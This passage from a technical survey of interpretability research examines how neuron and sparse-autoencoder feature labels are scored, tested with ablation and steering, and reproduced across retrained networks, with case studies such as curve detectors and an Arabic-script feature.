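The tests also need a correct label to alter. For neurons in the last layer, each of which gives the score for a known category, the correct label is that category. For hidden neurons, the researchers used the category with the highest intersection over union, which makes the tests easier for that score and F1 to pass.

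In a separate check, the researchers tested each score on neurons with known functions, measuring how consistently it ranked the right labels above the wrong ones. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1. F1 and intersection over union each averaged 0.81, recall 0.67, and correlation with top-and-random sampling 0.66. Most of these neurons came from last layers, and the researchers caution that hidden neurons may be different.

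Even F1 can mislead, because it depends on the activation threshold. The neuron that responds to subjects A and B has an activation above zero on 2,000 tokens about A and 8,000 about B. If any activation above zero counts, "A" has an F1 of 0.33 and "B" has 0.89. If only activations above 8 count, "A" has 0.66 and "B" has nearly 0. Correlation needs no threshold, and is 0.61 for "A", 0.77 for "B" and 0.96 for "A or B". But a sample of 25 top tokens and 25 random ones has an 82% chance of containing no tokens about B, and "A" will then look almost perfect.

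Every score is also computed as if the concept vector were correct, but both the people who rated images and those who assigned the original categories made mistakes. Oikarinen notes that ImageNet's labels contain errors and ambiguous cases, so some of the 13% of answers that counted as wrong may have been right. A careful rater who disagrees with the dataset can lower a label's score as much as a careless rater can.

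Sometimes there is no correct concept vector, because the label is too vague to define one. Huang and colleagues quote one of OpenAI's labels, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and ask whether it includes question marks. The answer determines whether a neuron that ignores question marks counts for or against the label. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", which leaves the scorer with a similar choice. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better than English for writing labels. A short program that returns 1 or 0 for each token would settle what counts, but many of the things neurons respond to would be hard to define this way.

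## Does the network use what the neuron appears to detect?

A label can predict a neuron's activation on every input and still give no information about how the neuron affects the output. The neuron's incoming weights determine when it activates, while separate outgoing weights determine how its activation affects later layers. If a neuron activates on every dog and nothing else, but its outgoing weights are all zero, the label "dogs" is perfect, yet removing the neuron would not change the network's outputs.

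Researchers test for an effect by changing the neuron's activation while the network is running, using ablation, activation patching or steering. Activation patching takes the activation produced by one input and inserts it while the network processes another, as Huang and colleagues did with their prompts about years. Steering holds the activation at a chosen value, often a high one, to see whether the output changes as the label suggests.

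### Do selective units matter more?

If networks rely on neurons with clear labels, ablating those neurons should do more damage than ablating others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested a version of this idea on three image classifiers. One recognised handwritten digits, one sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and one worked on ImageNet. For every unit, they calculated a class selectivity index:

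(*m* − *r*) / (*m* + *r*),

where *m* is the unit's average activation on its strongest class and *r* is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.8. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error rose on test images.

Selective units mattered no more than others. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from disabling it was 0.095 for the digit network and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, where early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units, including activation maximisation, "may be misleading".

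However, a unit can have a clear label without being selective for a single class. CIFAR-10 has four classes of vehicle and six of animal. A unit with an activation of 8 on every vehicle and 0 on every animal would be a perfect vehicle detector, but its class selectivity index would be only 0.5. A perfect animal detector would have an index of 0.29. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure selectivity for features. They got similar results with mutual information, which can also be high for units with information about several classes, so the choice of index probably doesn't explain the whole result.

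### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations but measured accuracy on each class separately. In a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, the images that most activated one unit showed beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy barely reflects such losses because a 23-point drop on one of 365 equally common classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

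Ablating any one of more than half the units in the same layer lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest of 365 drops, one per class, will be large partly by chance, so as a baseline Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer and ablated the new directions one at a time. The worst drops were smaller than for the original units. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted the loss in overall accuracy, but they found that ablating more selective units tended to cause a larger drop in the worst-affected class.

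Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of units from another classifier of places. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the network's recognition of ski resorts. The middle column shows the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places after the removals. Guessing would score 50%.

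| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The result was similar for other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%. Bau and colleagues ranked the units using training images and measured the drop on different images, so a lucky choice of units can't explain it.

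The four most important units for recognizing ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. These labels make sense for ski resorts, but Bau and colleagues chose the units for their importance and looked at the labels afterwards, when it is easy to find a connection. A harder test is to predict from a unit's labels which class its removal will hurt most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to do this, using each unit's match scores for a list of visual concepts. On networks it had not seen, it predicted the correct class, out of 365, 39% of the time.

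### Switching units on and off in an image generator

Bau and colleagues chose units by label in experiments on a network that generates pictures of churches. A unit in a generator is active before the picture exists, so it can't detect anything in the picture. Its label describes what appears in the part of the picture where the unit was active.

When researchers switched off the 20 units that best matched trees in an image-generating network, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. This is strong evidence that the 20 units together help produce trees, but weaker evidence about any one of them. Other units must have produced the trees that remained.

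"GAN Dissection" also reports an experiment that forced 20 "door" units to high values at chosen positions. Doors appeared on buildings, especially where there was already a window, in a size and style that suited the building. The same intervention almost never put a door in a tree or in the sky. So the units' effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing, which the label "door" leaves out.

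### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows only how a network copes without a unit that was there throughout training. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, wanted to know whether networks need selective units in the first place. They changed the quantity that training minimises to

classification error − *α* × average selectivity,

so that a negative *α* discourages selective units and a positive *α* encourages them. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

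In a ResNet18 trained normally on a reduced version of ImageNet, average selectivity was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6%. Discouraging selectivity until it fell to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6%, and at 0.12 accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tested. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 reduced accuracy by only 2 points.

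The networks might have kept their selectivity in combinations of units, where the penalty would not affect it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the weighted sum of units with the highest selectivity. These sums also became less selective, which suggests that training had reduced selectivity rather than moving it into combinations of units. But the sums hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so those layers may still have had selective directions that didn't line up with single units. In a later review, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they report that less selective networks also coped better with corrupted images, and suggest that class selectivity may be a "red herring".

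Most of these findings are compatible. A unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but many units matter a great deal for accuracy on a few classes. A network trained to have much less selective units can still be accurate, but this doesn't show that an ordinary network makes no use of its selective units.

The damage that ablation does to particular classes is evidence that selective units can matter, although Leavitt and Morcos's networks suggest that good performance doesn't require them. Training also affects how much depends on a single unit. Zhou and colleagues trained a network with dropout, randomly switching off half of a layer's units at each training step. Ablating single units in that layer then did much less damage to individual classes, and far fewer of the layer's units matched a concept.

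### The sentiment neuron

Radford and colleagues showed that a cut-off on the sentiment unit alone classified film reviews almost as well as all 4,096 units together. They inferred that this unit held almost all the sentiment information that the network retained. That doesn't follow, because units can duplicate each other's information, just as a second thermometer beside the first adds nothing but could replace it. The other 4,095 units could add little to the sentiment unit and still contain most of the same information.

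In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), Donnelly and Roegiest tested whether a network relies on its sentiment unit. Removing the unit barely changed a classifier's ability to recognise sentiment, and sometimes improved it. The classifier also did better with 100 randomly chosen units than with the sentiment unit. The unit was therefore a convenient place to read sentiment, but the information was spread widely through the network.

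These experiments concern a classifier that researchers attached to the network. The network's own task was to predict the next byte of a review, and a classifier can use information that the network doesn't use. So the results don't show whether the network relies on the unit when it generates text.

Radford and colleagues' steering experiment is more relevant to that question. They fixed the unit's value, and this mostly determined whether the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. Some reviews written at the negative setting still contained positive sentences, and one began "Great little item". The experiment shows that the unit can change the tone of the output. To show that the network normally needs the unit for this, researchers would have to remove it and check whether predictions got worse, particularly for words that express an opinion.

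The unit's label may also be too broad. Donnelly and Roegiest found that the set of activations containing the sentiment unit was especially sensitive to the end of a text. Radford and colleagues had earlier suggested that the network concentrated on the last few sentences, because their method did relatively worse on long documents. "The sentiment of the recent text" might therefore be a better label than "the sentiment of the review".

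More recent work has looked for directions that represent sentiment, rather than single neurons. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* finds that one direction captures most of sentiment in a range of language models, and that intervening on this direction affects their performance on sentiment tasks. A network can therefore represent sentiment with something close to a single variable even if no single neuron represents it.

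### How interventions can mislead

Suppose that a network labels a picture as a dog whenever the activations of two neurons add up to more than 0.5, and that each neuron has an activation of 1 on dogs and 0 on everything else. Ablating either neuron alone changes nothing, but ablating both stops the network from recognising any dogs. A researcher who ablated neurons one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) finds that several units in a real network represented the same features. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that reliance on single-unit ablation could explain why earlier studies of selectivity disagreed.

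Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), cited by Hu and colleagues, removed some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Later components partly made up for the removal, by an amount that varied from input to input, so the change in the output understated what the heads normally contributed.

An intervention can overstate a component's importance too. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain region immediately stopped the birds from singing properly. But birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered their song. The sudden silencing had apparently disrupted other regions that could function without the silenced one.

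The replacement value matters as well. In Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, setting units to their average activations did considerably more damage than setting them to zero. One possible reason is that an average can be a value the unit rarely has. For example, the sentiment unit's activations on film reviews form two separate humps, so its average probably lies between them, where few reviews fall.

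Patching avoids this problem for the single neuron, because the new value comes from a real input, but that value may never occur naturally alongside the values in the rest of the layer. Steering with extreme values is riskier, since the network may respond in ways it never does in ordinary use. Bau and colleagues limited this risk by forcing each door unit only to the level it exceeds 1% of the time, but all 20 units may rarely reach that level together in one spot.

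An average effect can hide opposite effects on different inputs. If steering a neuron makes a favourable review 20 percentage points more likely on 70 prompts and 20 points less likely on 30 others, the average is a gain of 8 points. That looks like a weak effect in the expected direction, but the effect is strong on every prompt and in the wrong direction on 30 of them. In Zhou and colleagues' ablations, too, some classes gained slightly while others lost. Reporting the effect on each input, or at least on each class, would reveal these differences.

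### Labels based on outputs and weights

Researchers can also label a neuron by its effect, instead of using interventions to check a label based on its inputs. In a language model, each MLP neuron adds its output weights, multiplied by its activation, to the hidden state. The model later multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the neuron's output weights by the same matrix therefore shows how the neuron directly affects each token's score. If the result is 3 for "York" and −2 for "Jersey", an activation of 2 raises the score for "York" by roughly 6 and lowers the score for "Jersey" by roughly 4.

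The calculation needs no dataset, but it leaves out everything that later layers do with the neuron's output. It works best where the hidden state is already close to the form it has when it reaches the final matrix, so Avrahamy and colleagues used middle and late layers when they studied Llama. The neuron's effect also depends on the sign of its activation. In many current models, the activation is the product of two terms, one of which can easily be negative. A negative activation would make this neuron raise the score of "Jersey" relative to "York".

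Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe work by Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) that examines both the inputs that activate a feature and how the feature changes the token scores. Their own method for transcoder features, WeightLens, lists the tokens that a feature's input weights favour unusually strongly, then runs each token through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature. They added this check because many features depend on context, which can make the weights alone misleading. They could not check the tokens on the output side in the same way, so they treat them as an optional part of the label.

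Avrahamy and colleagues found that descriptions based on a neuron's input weights often don't match its behaviour. For each component of a neuron's input weights, a language model wrote a description, then 40 texts that fitted it and 40 that didn't. A description passed if the neuron's activations were significantly higher on the texts that fitted. Depending on the model and layer, between 46% and 71% of descriptions passed, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. The rest failed even though the language model had also seen texts on which the component was strongly active when writing them. Some of the failed descriptions may be right about a component that is too weak to change the activation much.

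It is hard to say how often a neuron's input label disagrees with its output label, because the answer depends on how similar two labels must be to count as agreeing. Huang and colleagues' swaps suggest that OpenAI's input-based labels are often a poor guide to a neuron's effects, since choosing neurons by label usually worked no better than choosing them at random. But two different labels can both be right. A neuron that activates on "New" and raises the score for "York" needs both an input label and an output label. So does the neuron in Neo and colleagues' study that was active before chart positions and passport numbers and favoured the word "number" in each case.

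## Do the findings recur when the work is repeated?

Suppose a researcher reports that a neuron activates on "New" and raises the score for "York". Another team could check the report in three ways:

- **Rerunning** means repeating the same analysis on the same network and dataset. A trained network is a fixed program, so the activations should be the same apart from rounding. If they differ, someone made a mistake or the published description left out a step.
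- **Relabelling** means describing the same neuron again with a different annotator, labelling model or sample of inputs. If the labels disagree, the evidence was not enough to determine the label, though one of the labels may still be right.
- **Retraining** means training the network again from different random starting values and looking for a matching neuron. If there isn't one, the neuron depended on the details of one training run.

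A description of a neuron can still be correct for the original network even if the neuron is missing from a retrained one. Its absence would count only against a broader claim, such as that language models in general have a "New York" neuron. Finding a neuron in every network also doesn't establish that its label is right, because the same label could be wrong in all of them.

### Relabelling the same neuron

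Labels agree most easily when the categories are few and broad. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with only 15 features on sentences from a language model's reasoning through problems. Another language model labelled each feature from 100 of its top sentences and 100 random sentences from the same group. Its label matched a person's for 14 of the 15 features.

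SAEs for language models usually have thousands of features, many of them much more specific. *DECODE* (2026), drawing on earlier literature, lists contradictory labels from different labelling models as a frequent problem for such features, but as a general observation rather than a measured rate.

People can also agree on a label but disagree about what it covers. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants labelled two features of an SAE for images and then predicted the features' activations. Most named the concepts "branches" and "water", as the language model Gemma had, but their predictions varied widely.

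Most measurements of agreement concern how interpretable a feature is, not what its label should be. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), raters saw several passages that activated a feature and one that didn't, and tried to pick out the intruder. Two people's success rates on 40 features correlated at 0.87, although each feature had only three to five trials. On a set of 56 features, the correlation between human and model success rates ranged from 0.64 to 0.84 and was lowest for the smallest model. So raters largely find the same features easy, whereas the annotators in the BERT study differed almost threefold in how many patterns they reported. But raters who agree on the intruder may still disagree on the label, since both can spot it when one thinks the feature detects "spider" and the other "spider web".

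*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) tries to separate the reasons scores vary. Two models, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, labelled each feature from the same ten top passages, and Gemini Flash scored both sets of labels. Any systematic difference in scores therefore came from the labelling model. Gemini Flash also wrote three paraphrases of each label and scored them on the same passages, to see how much the score depended on wording alone. The study concludes that such procedural choices are the main source of variance in scores. The paraphrase test may understate the effect of wording, because the same model wrote and scored the paraphrases.

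To measure how much a label depends on the sample, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the bootstrap, a statistical method that imitates collecting new data by resampling the old:

1. Make many new datasets by drawing inputs at random from the probing dataset. Each input goes back after every draw, so a new dataset can contain it twice or not at all.
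2. Run the labelling method on each new dataset.
3. Report how often each concept came out as the label.

For example, the spider-web feature's fifth-highest image showed a web with no spider. Suppose it was the only such image near the top, and that an annotator would answer "spider web" if it appeared and "spider" if it didn't. If each new dataset has as many images as the original, *n*, the chance that it leaves out that image is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, or about 37%. The procedure would then give "spider web" a probability of about 63% and "spider" about 37%, which would show that the label depends on one image.

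A label can stay the same when the work is repeated and still be wrong. Resampling the million tokens for the A and B neuron would give the label "A" practically every time. Similarly, resampling Quora questions could never produce the Wikipedia sentences that cast doubt on the "song titles" label for a BERT neuron.

### Looking for the same neuron in a retrained network

Neuron 17 in one network has no special connection to neuron 17 in another, because training could have put the same neurons in any order. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compared small image classifiers trained from different random starting values by correlating features with the same number. On CIFAR-10 the average correlation was 0.005, partly because this method did not pair each feature with its counterpart in the other network. Aligning the two sets of features raised the average to 0.902. This shows that the networks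 held similar information, but not that single neurons recurred.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for individual counterparts. They used five networks with the design of GPT-2 medium, trained on the same data from different random starting values. After running 100 million tokens through all five, they calculated the correlation between every neuron in one network and every neuron in each of the other four. A neuron's score, called its excess correlation, is the average over those four networks of

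(highest correlation with any neuron) − (highest correlation with any randomly rotated neuron).

The rotated neurons are random mixtures of the real neurons in a layer. Networks trained on the same data contain much of the same information, so some of these mixtures will also resemble the original neuron. Subtracting the mixtures' best correlation from the real neurons' best leaves the part of the match that depends on looking at single neurons. If a neuron's best matches have an average correlation of 0.80 and its best rotated matches average 0.20, its excess correlation is 0.60.

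Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its score was above 0.5, while acknowledging that no threshold is principled. They repeated the analysis on two other designs:

| Network | Neurons | Share that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.23% |
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.16% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% |

(The paper also gives a count for GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons, which is 1.27%. A rerun could settle which figure is right.)

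The choice of comparison network made little difference. Gurnee and colleagues found each neuron's best match in each of the four networks, and the gap between the strongest and weakest of these matches averaged only 0.049. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths in their networks.

The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. Many were active on one particular word or piece of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron was most active on the letter itself and less active on tokens that began with it. Others were active after a token containing a comma, or in medical text. Gurnee and colleagues checked many of these descriptions by turning them into labels and calculating how much of the variance in a neuron's activation each label explained. For a yes-or-no label, this is the square of the correlation between label and activation, so it tests the whole range of activations,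 not just the top examples. They acknowledge that many of their other interpretations relied on manual analysis.

A neuron can score low because training combined the same subjects differently in different networks, so a low score does not show that 95% to 99% of neurons respond to things that no other network has a neuron for. Suppose a neuron in one network responds equally to subjects A and B, and a neuron in another responds equally to A and C. If the three subjects are rare, equally common and do not overlap, the correlation between the two neurons is slightly below 0.5. Neither neuron would count as universal, even though both networks have a neuron that responds to A.

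The share also isn't a count of distinct meanings, because several neurons may match the same counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that seemed to be duplicates, including 105 that responded to the marker at the beginning of a text.

### Do larger networks have fewer recurring neurons?

The higher share in GPT-2 small made Gurnee and colleagues wonder whether recurring neurons become rarer as networks grow, a question they left open. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the score itself could produce such a difference. If the best correlation with a rotated neuron grows with network size faster than the best correlation with a real one, the excess will shrink even though the matches are improving. For example:

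| | Best real match | Best rotated match | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron in a small network | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Neuron in a large network | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The neuron in the large network has the better match, but only the one in the small network passes the threshold.

Shi and colleagues raise this as a possibility but don't measure it for neurons. They did find the effect in a different score, which measures how similarly two whole networks represent a set of inputs. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, correcting the highest score across layers for chance turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85).

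It is less obvious whether the subtracted term grows between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The larger network has 2.7 times as many rotated neurons to search, which would raise the highest chance correlation by about 5% under the formula for the best of many correlations. But its layers are also wider, with 4,096 neurons instead of 3,072, and a random mixture of more neurons tends to resemble any one of them less. If activations varied equally in every direction, the extra width would lower the chance correlation by about 13%, more than cancelling the increase. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the change has to be measured.

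Pythia-160M provides some evidence that size alone doesn't explain the high share in GPT-2 small, whether through the subtracted term or through a real decline in recurrence. It has as many neurons as GPT-2 small, but Gurnee and colleagues found that its correlations, including those with rotated neurons, were distributed almost exactly like those of GPT-2 medium. The comparison is imperfect because the Pythia and GPT-2 networks were trained on different data. Shi and colleagues suggest recalculating the shares with the same baseline for every size, which would show how much of the difference between the two GPT-2 networks remains.

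### Retraining the SAE instead of the network

Researchers can retrain an SAE without retraining the network, which changes only how the network's activations are divided into features. Paulo and Belrose did this for Llama 3 8B and found that two SAEs shared 30% of their features. That figure isn't comparable with the 1% to 5% for neurons, which comes from comparing different networks.

Their program pairs the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average similarity of the pairs, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A feature counts as shared if it gets the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

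Two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features by this rule. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more and found that about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of recurring in each other SAE, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So some features recur reliably and others hardly ever do. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same division in 96 SAEs for GPT-2, where most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

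Features without a counterpart can still have good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its paired feature in the second SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair because the first label scored well and the second badly, so the example shows only that such cases exist. On average, features that recurred in more SAEs had higher-scoring labels.

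### How size and threshold change the share

Shares of recurring features depend heavily on how many features the SAE has:

| Network | Features in the SAE | Share that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 15 | 93% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

The first row comes from Venhoff and colleagues, who retrained their 15-feature SAE five times. The networks differ in other ways, and the rules differ too, since Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. But when Paulo and Belrose varied the number of features for the same network, the share again fell as the number rose.

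Overlap falls when more features may be active at once and rises with longer training. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with an older type of SAE. Earlier studies that used this type with fewer features had reported that over 90% of features recurred in GPT-2. Reusing the starting values can also produce a high share of matches. Google used the same random seed for every SAE in its Gemma 2 collection, which may exaggerate how well features match between layers.

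The threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so features can count as the same while pointing in noticeably different directions. A small change can also matter a great deal. Suppose one SAE has three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a second SAE has features along

(2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3.

No feature in the first SAE has a similarity above 2/3 to any feature in the second, so none recur at a threshold of 0.7, but all of them recur at 0.6. In practice, the choice of threshold has less effect when most similarities are well above or well below it, as they were for Paulo and Belrose. The matching method seems to matter less than the threshold. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced their rule, which lets several features share a counterpart, with one-to-one pairing, they got nearly the same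 matches.

### Different features in the same subspace

Features may fail to recur because two SAEs cover the same space but divide it along different axes, as in the three-dimensional example. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. They took the features that recurred in almost no other run and looked at the subspace these features spanned, meaning all the directions one can make by adding them in different proportions. The subspaces were similar from run to run. A classifier trained to recognise one SAE's rarely recurring features from their directions also worked about as well on another SAE.

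This makes it less likely that the features are just noise, but the shared subspace is large. By one measure, it has 59% to 65% as many dimensions as the whole layer, and a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace that size. Any two subspaces this large will be somewhat similar, so the classifier is the more convincing evidence. The finding also doesn't make the labels of individual features more reproducible, because a subspace with so many dimensions has no short description.

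*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) tested whether features recur in retrained networks by applying an SAE trained on one copy of Pythia-70M to copies trained from other random starting values. Depending on the layer, between 0% and 8.3% of the features had activations that correlated above 0.5 with their activations in the original network. Rotating the new network's activations to line up with the original's raised the share to between 15.1% and 50.8%, so at least about half of the features still fell short. The experiment concerns the hidden state, where no nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so it doesn't show that MLP neurons differ between networks only by a rotation.

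### What researchers make public

To rerun a study, another team needs the network, the probing dataset and the code. Gurnee and colleagues released all their code and data, and the networks they studied are also public. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) later applied the same score and threshold to five GPT-2 small networks at different points in training. Paulo and Belrose released their matching code, and Venhoff and colleagues released their code and results. Huang and colleagues were able to test OpenAI's GPT-2 labels because OpenAI had released them.

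Code alone may not be enough to repeat the labelling. Another annotator also needs the examples that the first one saw, and the developer of the labelling model may have withdrawn it. Saved activations let readers check a label without running the network again, but saving one number for each of GPT-2 medium's 98,304 neurons on each of 100 million tokens means storing nearly 10 trillion numbers. A random sample of inputs with their activations is much smaller, and lets readers look for responses that the printed examples leave out.

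*Understanding AI from the Inside* cites recent calls for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and potentially refute. Its accompanying notebooks reproduce key findings from the methods it surveys. It is unclear whether anyone has audited how often published neuron studies release their code, activations or random samples, so these examples of good practice may not be typical.

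## What should a claim about one neuron report?

Released code and activations let other people check a label, but readers also need to know which checks the researcher has already made. Two unusually thorough investigations, one of neurons in an image classifier and one of an SAE feature in a language model, are examples of good support for a label. They also show how much can remain uncertain despite that support.

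### Ten neurons that detect curves

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. They split the statement that these neurons detect curves into four claims: curves themselves cause the neurons to activate, many kinds of curve do so, the neurons have no other important function, and together the ten neurons respond to curves in every orientation.

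Much of the work concerned one neuron, which was active in about 11% of cases. Many of the images that activated it most showed clocks, so a researcher who saw only the top examples might have labelled it "clocks". Cammarata and colleagues used the weights to find what in each image activated the neuron. Before the nonlinear function is applied, each activation in the previous layer contributes exactly its value multiplied by its weight. They turned these contributions into pictures, which showed curves.

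Cammarata then sampled over 800 images evenly across the neuron's range of activations and sorted them by hand without seeing the activations. Nearly all the strongest activations were on curves of the right orientation. But strong activations are rare, and curves and imperfect curves together accounted for only 55% of the neuron's total activation. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, because the contributions showed faint curves in many images he had marked as unrelated. They may be right, especially since he had begun to see afterimages of curves. However, re-examining only the images that count against a label can only make the label look better. A second person could have sorted the same images, also without seeing the activations.

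Cammarata and colleagues got clearer evidence from drawings of curves in every orientation and many radii. Some of these drawings raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and filling made little difference, so the neuron doesn't need a clock face or a particular texture. They also drew angles to test whether any shape with an edge in the right direction would activate the neuron. Angles had a weaker effect, which grew as the corners became rounder. When they varied the orientation of natural images, each neuron's activation rose and fell in a bell shape around its preferred orientation.

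Barely visible differences in a drawn curve sometimes changed the neuron's activation by several standard deviations, so the label predicts the neuron's average response better than its response to a single image.

A follow-up paper, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), uses the weights to explain how the network builds curve neurons from lines and edges. The researchers then wrote a small network by hand using the same ideas. Its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the original ones did, across a range of radii and orientations. A seriously wrong account of the mechanism would probably have failed this test, although a different mechanism could still produce similar responses.

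This evidence shows what activates the neurons, but not what the classifier would lose without them. The precision of the label is also unknown. Cammarata and colleagues didn't calculate it because most of the images that Cammarata had sorted as curves activated the neuron weakly or not at all, and they suspected that labelling errors would dominate the result. Their measurements also showed two large gaps in the orientations the ten neurons cover, which neurons that respond to two orientations at once help to fill. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors in the gaps that had not been apparent from single neurons.

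### A feature for Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues studied an SAE feature in a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. They thought the feature responded to Arabic script. Because Arabic script has its own characters, a short program could estimate how likely each piece of text was to be Arabic, which avoided the labelling errors that affected the curve study.

| Test | Result | What it counts against |
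|---|---|---|
| Share of active tokens in Arabic script (recall) | 81% overall, from 25% for the weakest activations to 98% above 5 | A feature with several unrelated meanings |
| Correlation with the program's judgement on 40 million tokens | 0.74 | A feature for only a small part of Arabic text |
| Setting the feature to zero | The model predicted Arabic characters less well | A pattern in the data that the network doesn't use |
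| Holding the feature at its maximum after a list of numbers | The output changed in the way the label predicts | The same |
| Searching all the neurons | Only one had any Arabic in its top 20, with a single example | A feature that merely copies a neuron |
| Searching a second network, trained from different starting values | The closest feature had a correlation of 0.91 | An accident of one training run |

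Only 0.13% of the tokens were Arabic, so the feature's recall of 81% is over 600 times that of a feature active at random. Even so, the description "Arabic script" is slightly too broad. The feature was inactive on the prefix "al-", which activated another feature instead. When the model split an Arabic character into several tokens, the feature was usually active only on the last one.

Imperfect agreement can also come from errors in the program. A second feature responded to DNA sequences, but the program missed sequences that activated the feature and contained spaces or punctuation.

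Bricken and colleagues compared the Arabic feature with single neurons but not with random directions. They also used a one-layer model, where ablation is easier to interpret because no later layers can compensate. They acknowledge that they cherry-picked features that were easy to analyse, and that it would be hard to write a program to recognise something such as text about fantasy games. Their results show that well-supported features exist, but not that a typical feature would be as well supported.

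### What published guidelines ask for

Leavitt and Morcos, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, show how to turn a vague claim into one that could fail. They start with "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function, which no experiment could refute. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable but weak, since they could exist without the network relying on them. A better prediction is that ablating them will reduce accuracy. The strongest version predicts that ablating curve neurons should reduce accuracy on round objects, with a larger drop for more selective neurons. It also includes the rival prediction that, if the network relies mainly on combinations of neurons, removing a direction that represents curves should do more damage than removing any one neuron.

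Oikarinen, Yan and Weng deal only with labels for what activates a neuron. They recommend testing a label on data that wasn't used to write it, with a score that falls when the label is too broad or too narrow. They argue that most mistakes are one of these two kinds. A label is too narrow if it names only one of a neuron's several meanings, and "birds" is too broad for a neuron that responds to birds only when they are flying.

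Hu and colleagues propose principles for explaining a network's computation, and labeling a neuron only starts that explanation. A researcher should treat it as a hypothesis that the neuron is the right unit to study, and find out whether later layers use the information it carries. The researcher should then examine the neuron's role, how that role depends on other components, and what stays the same in other networks. The method of measurement can affect every answer. Hu and colleagues expect researchers to revisit earlier answers as evidence comes in, so they don't offer the principles as a checklist.

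Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, proposes a single score, the average of four measurements between 0 and 1:

- **Selectivity** measures how well the activation separates images that fit the label from images that don't.
- **Causal impact** measures how much the network's final description of an image changes when the neuron is ablated or its activation doubled.
- **Robustness** measures how stable the activation is when the images are distorted but people can still recognise them.
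- **Human consistency** is the share of activating images in which people recognise the concept.

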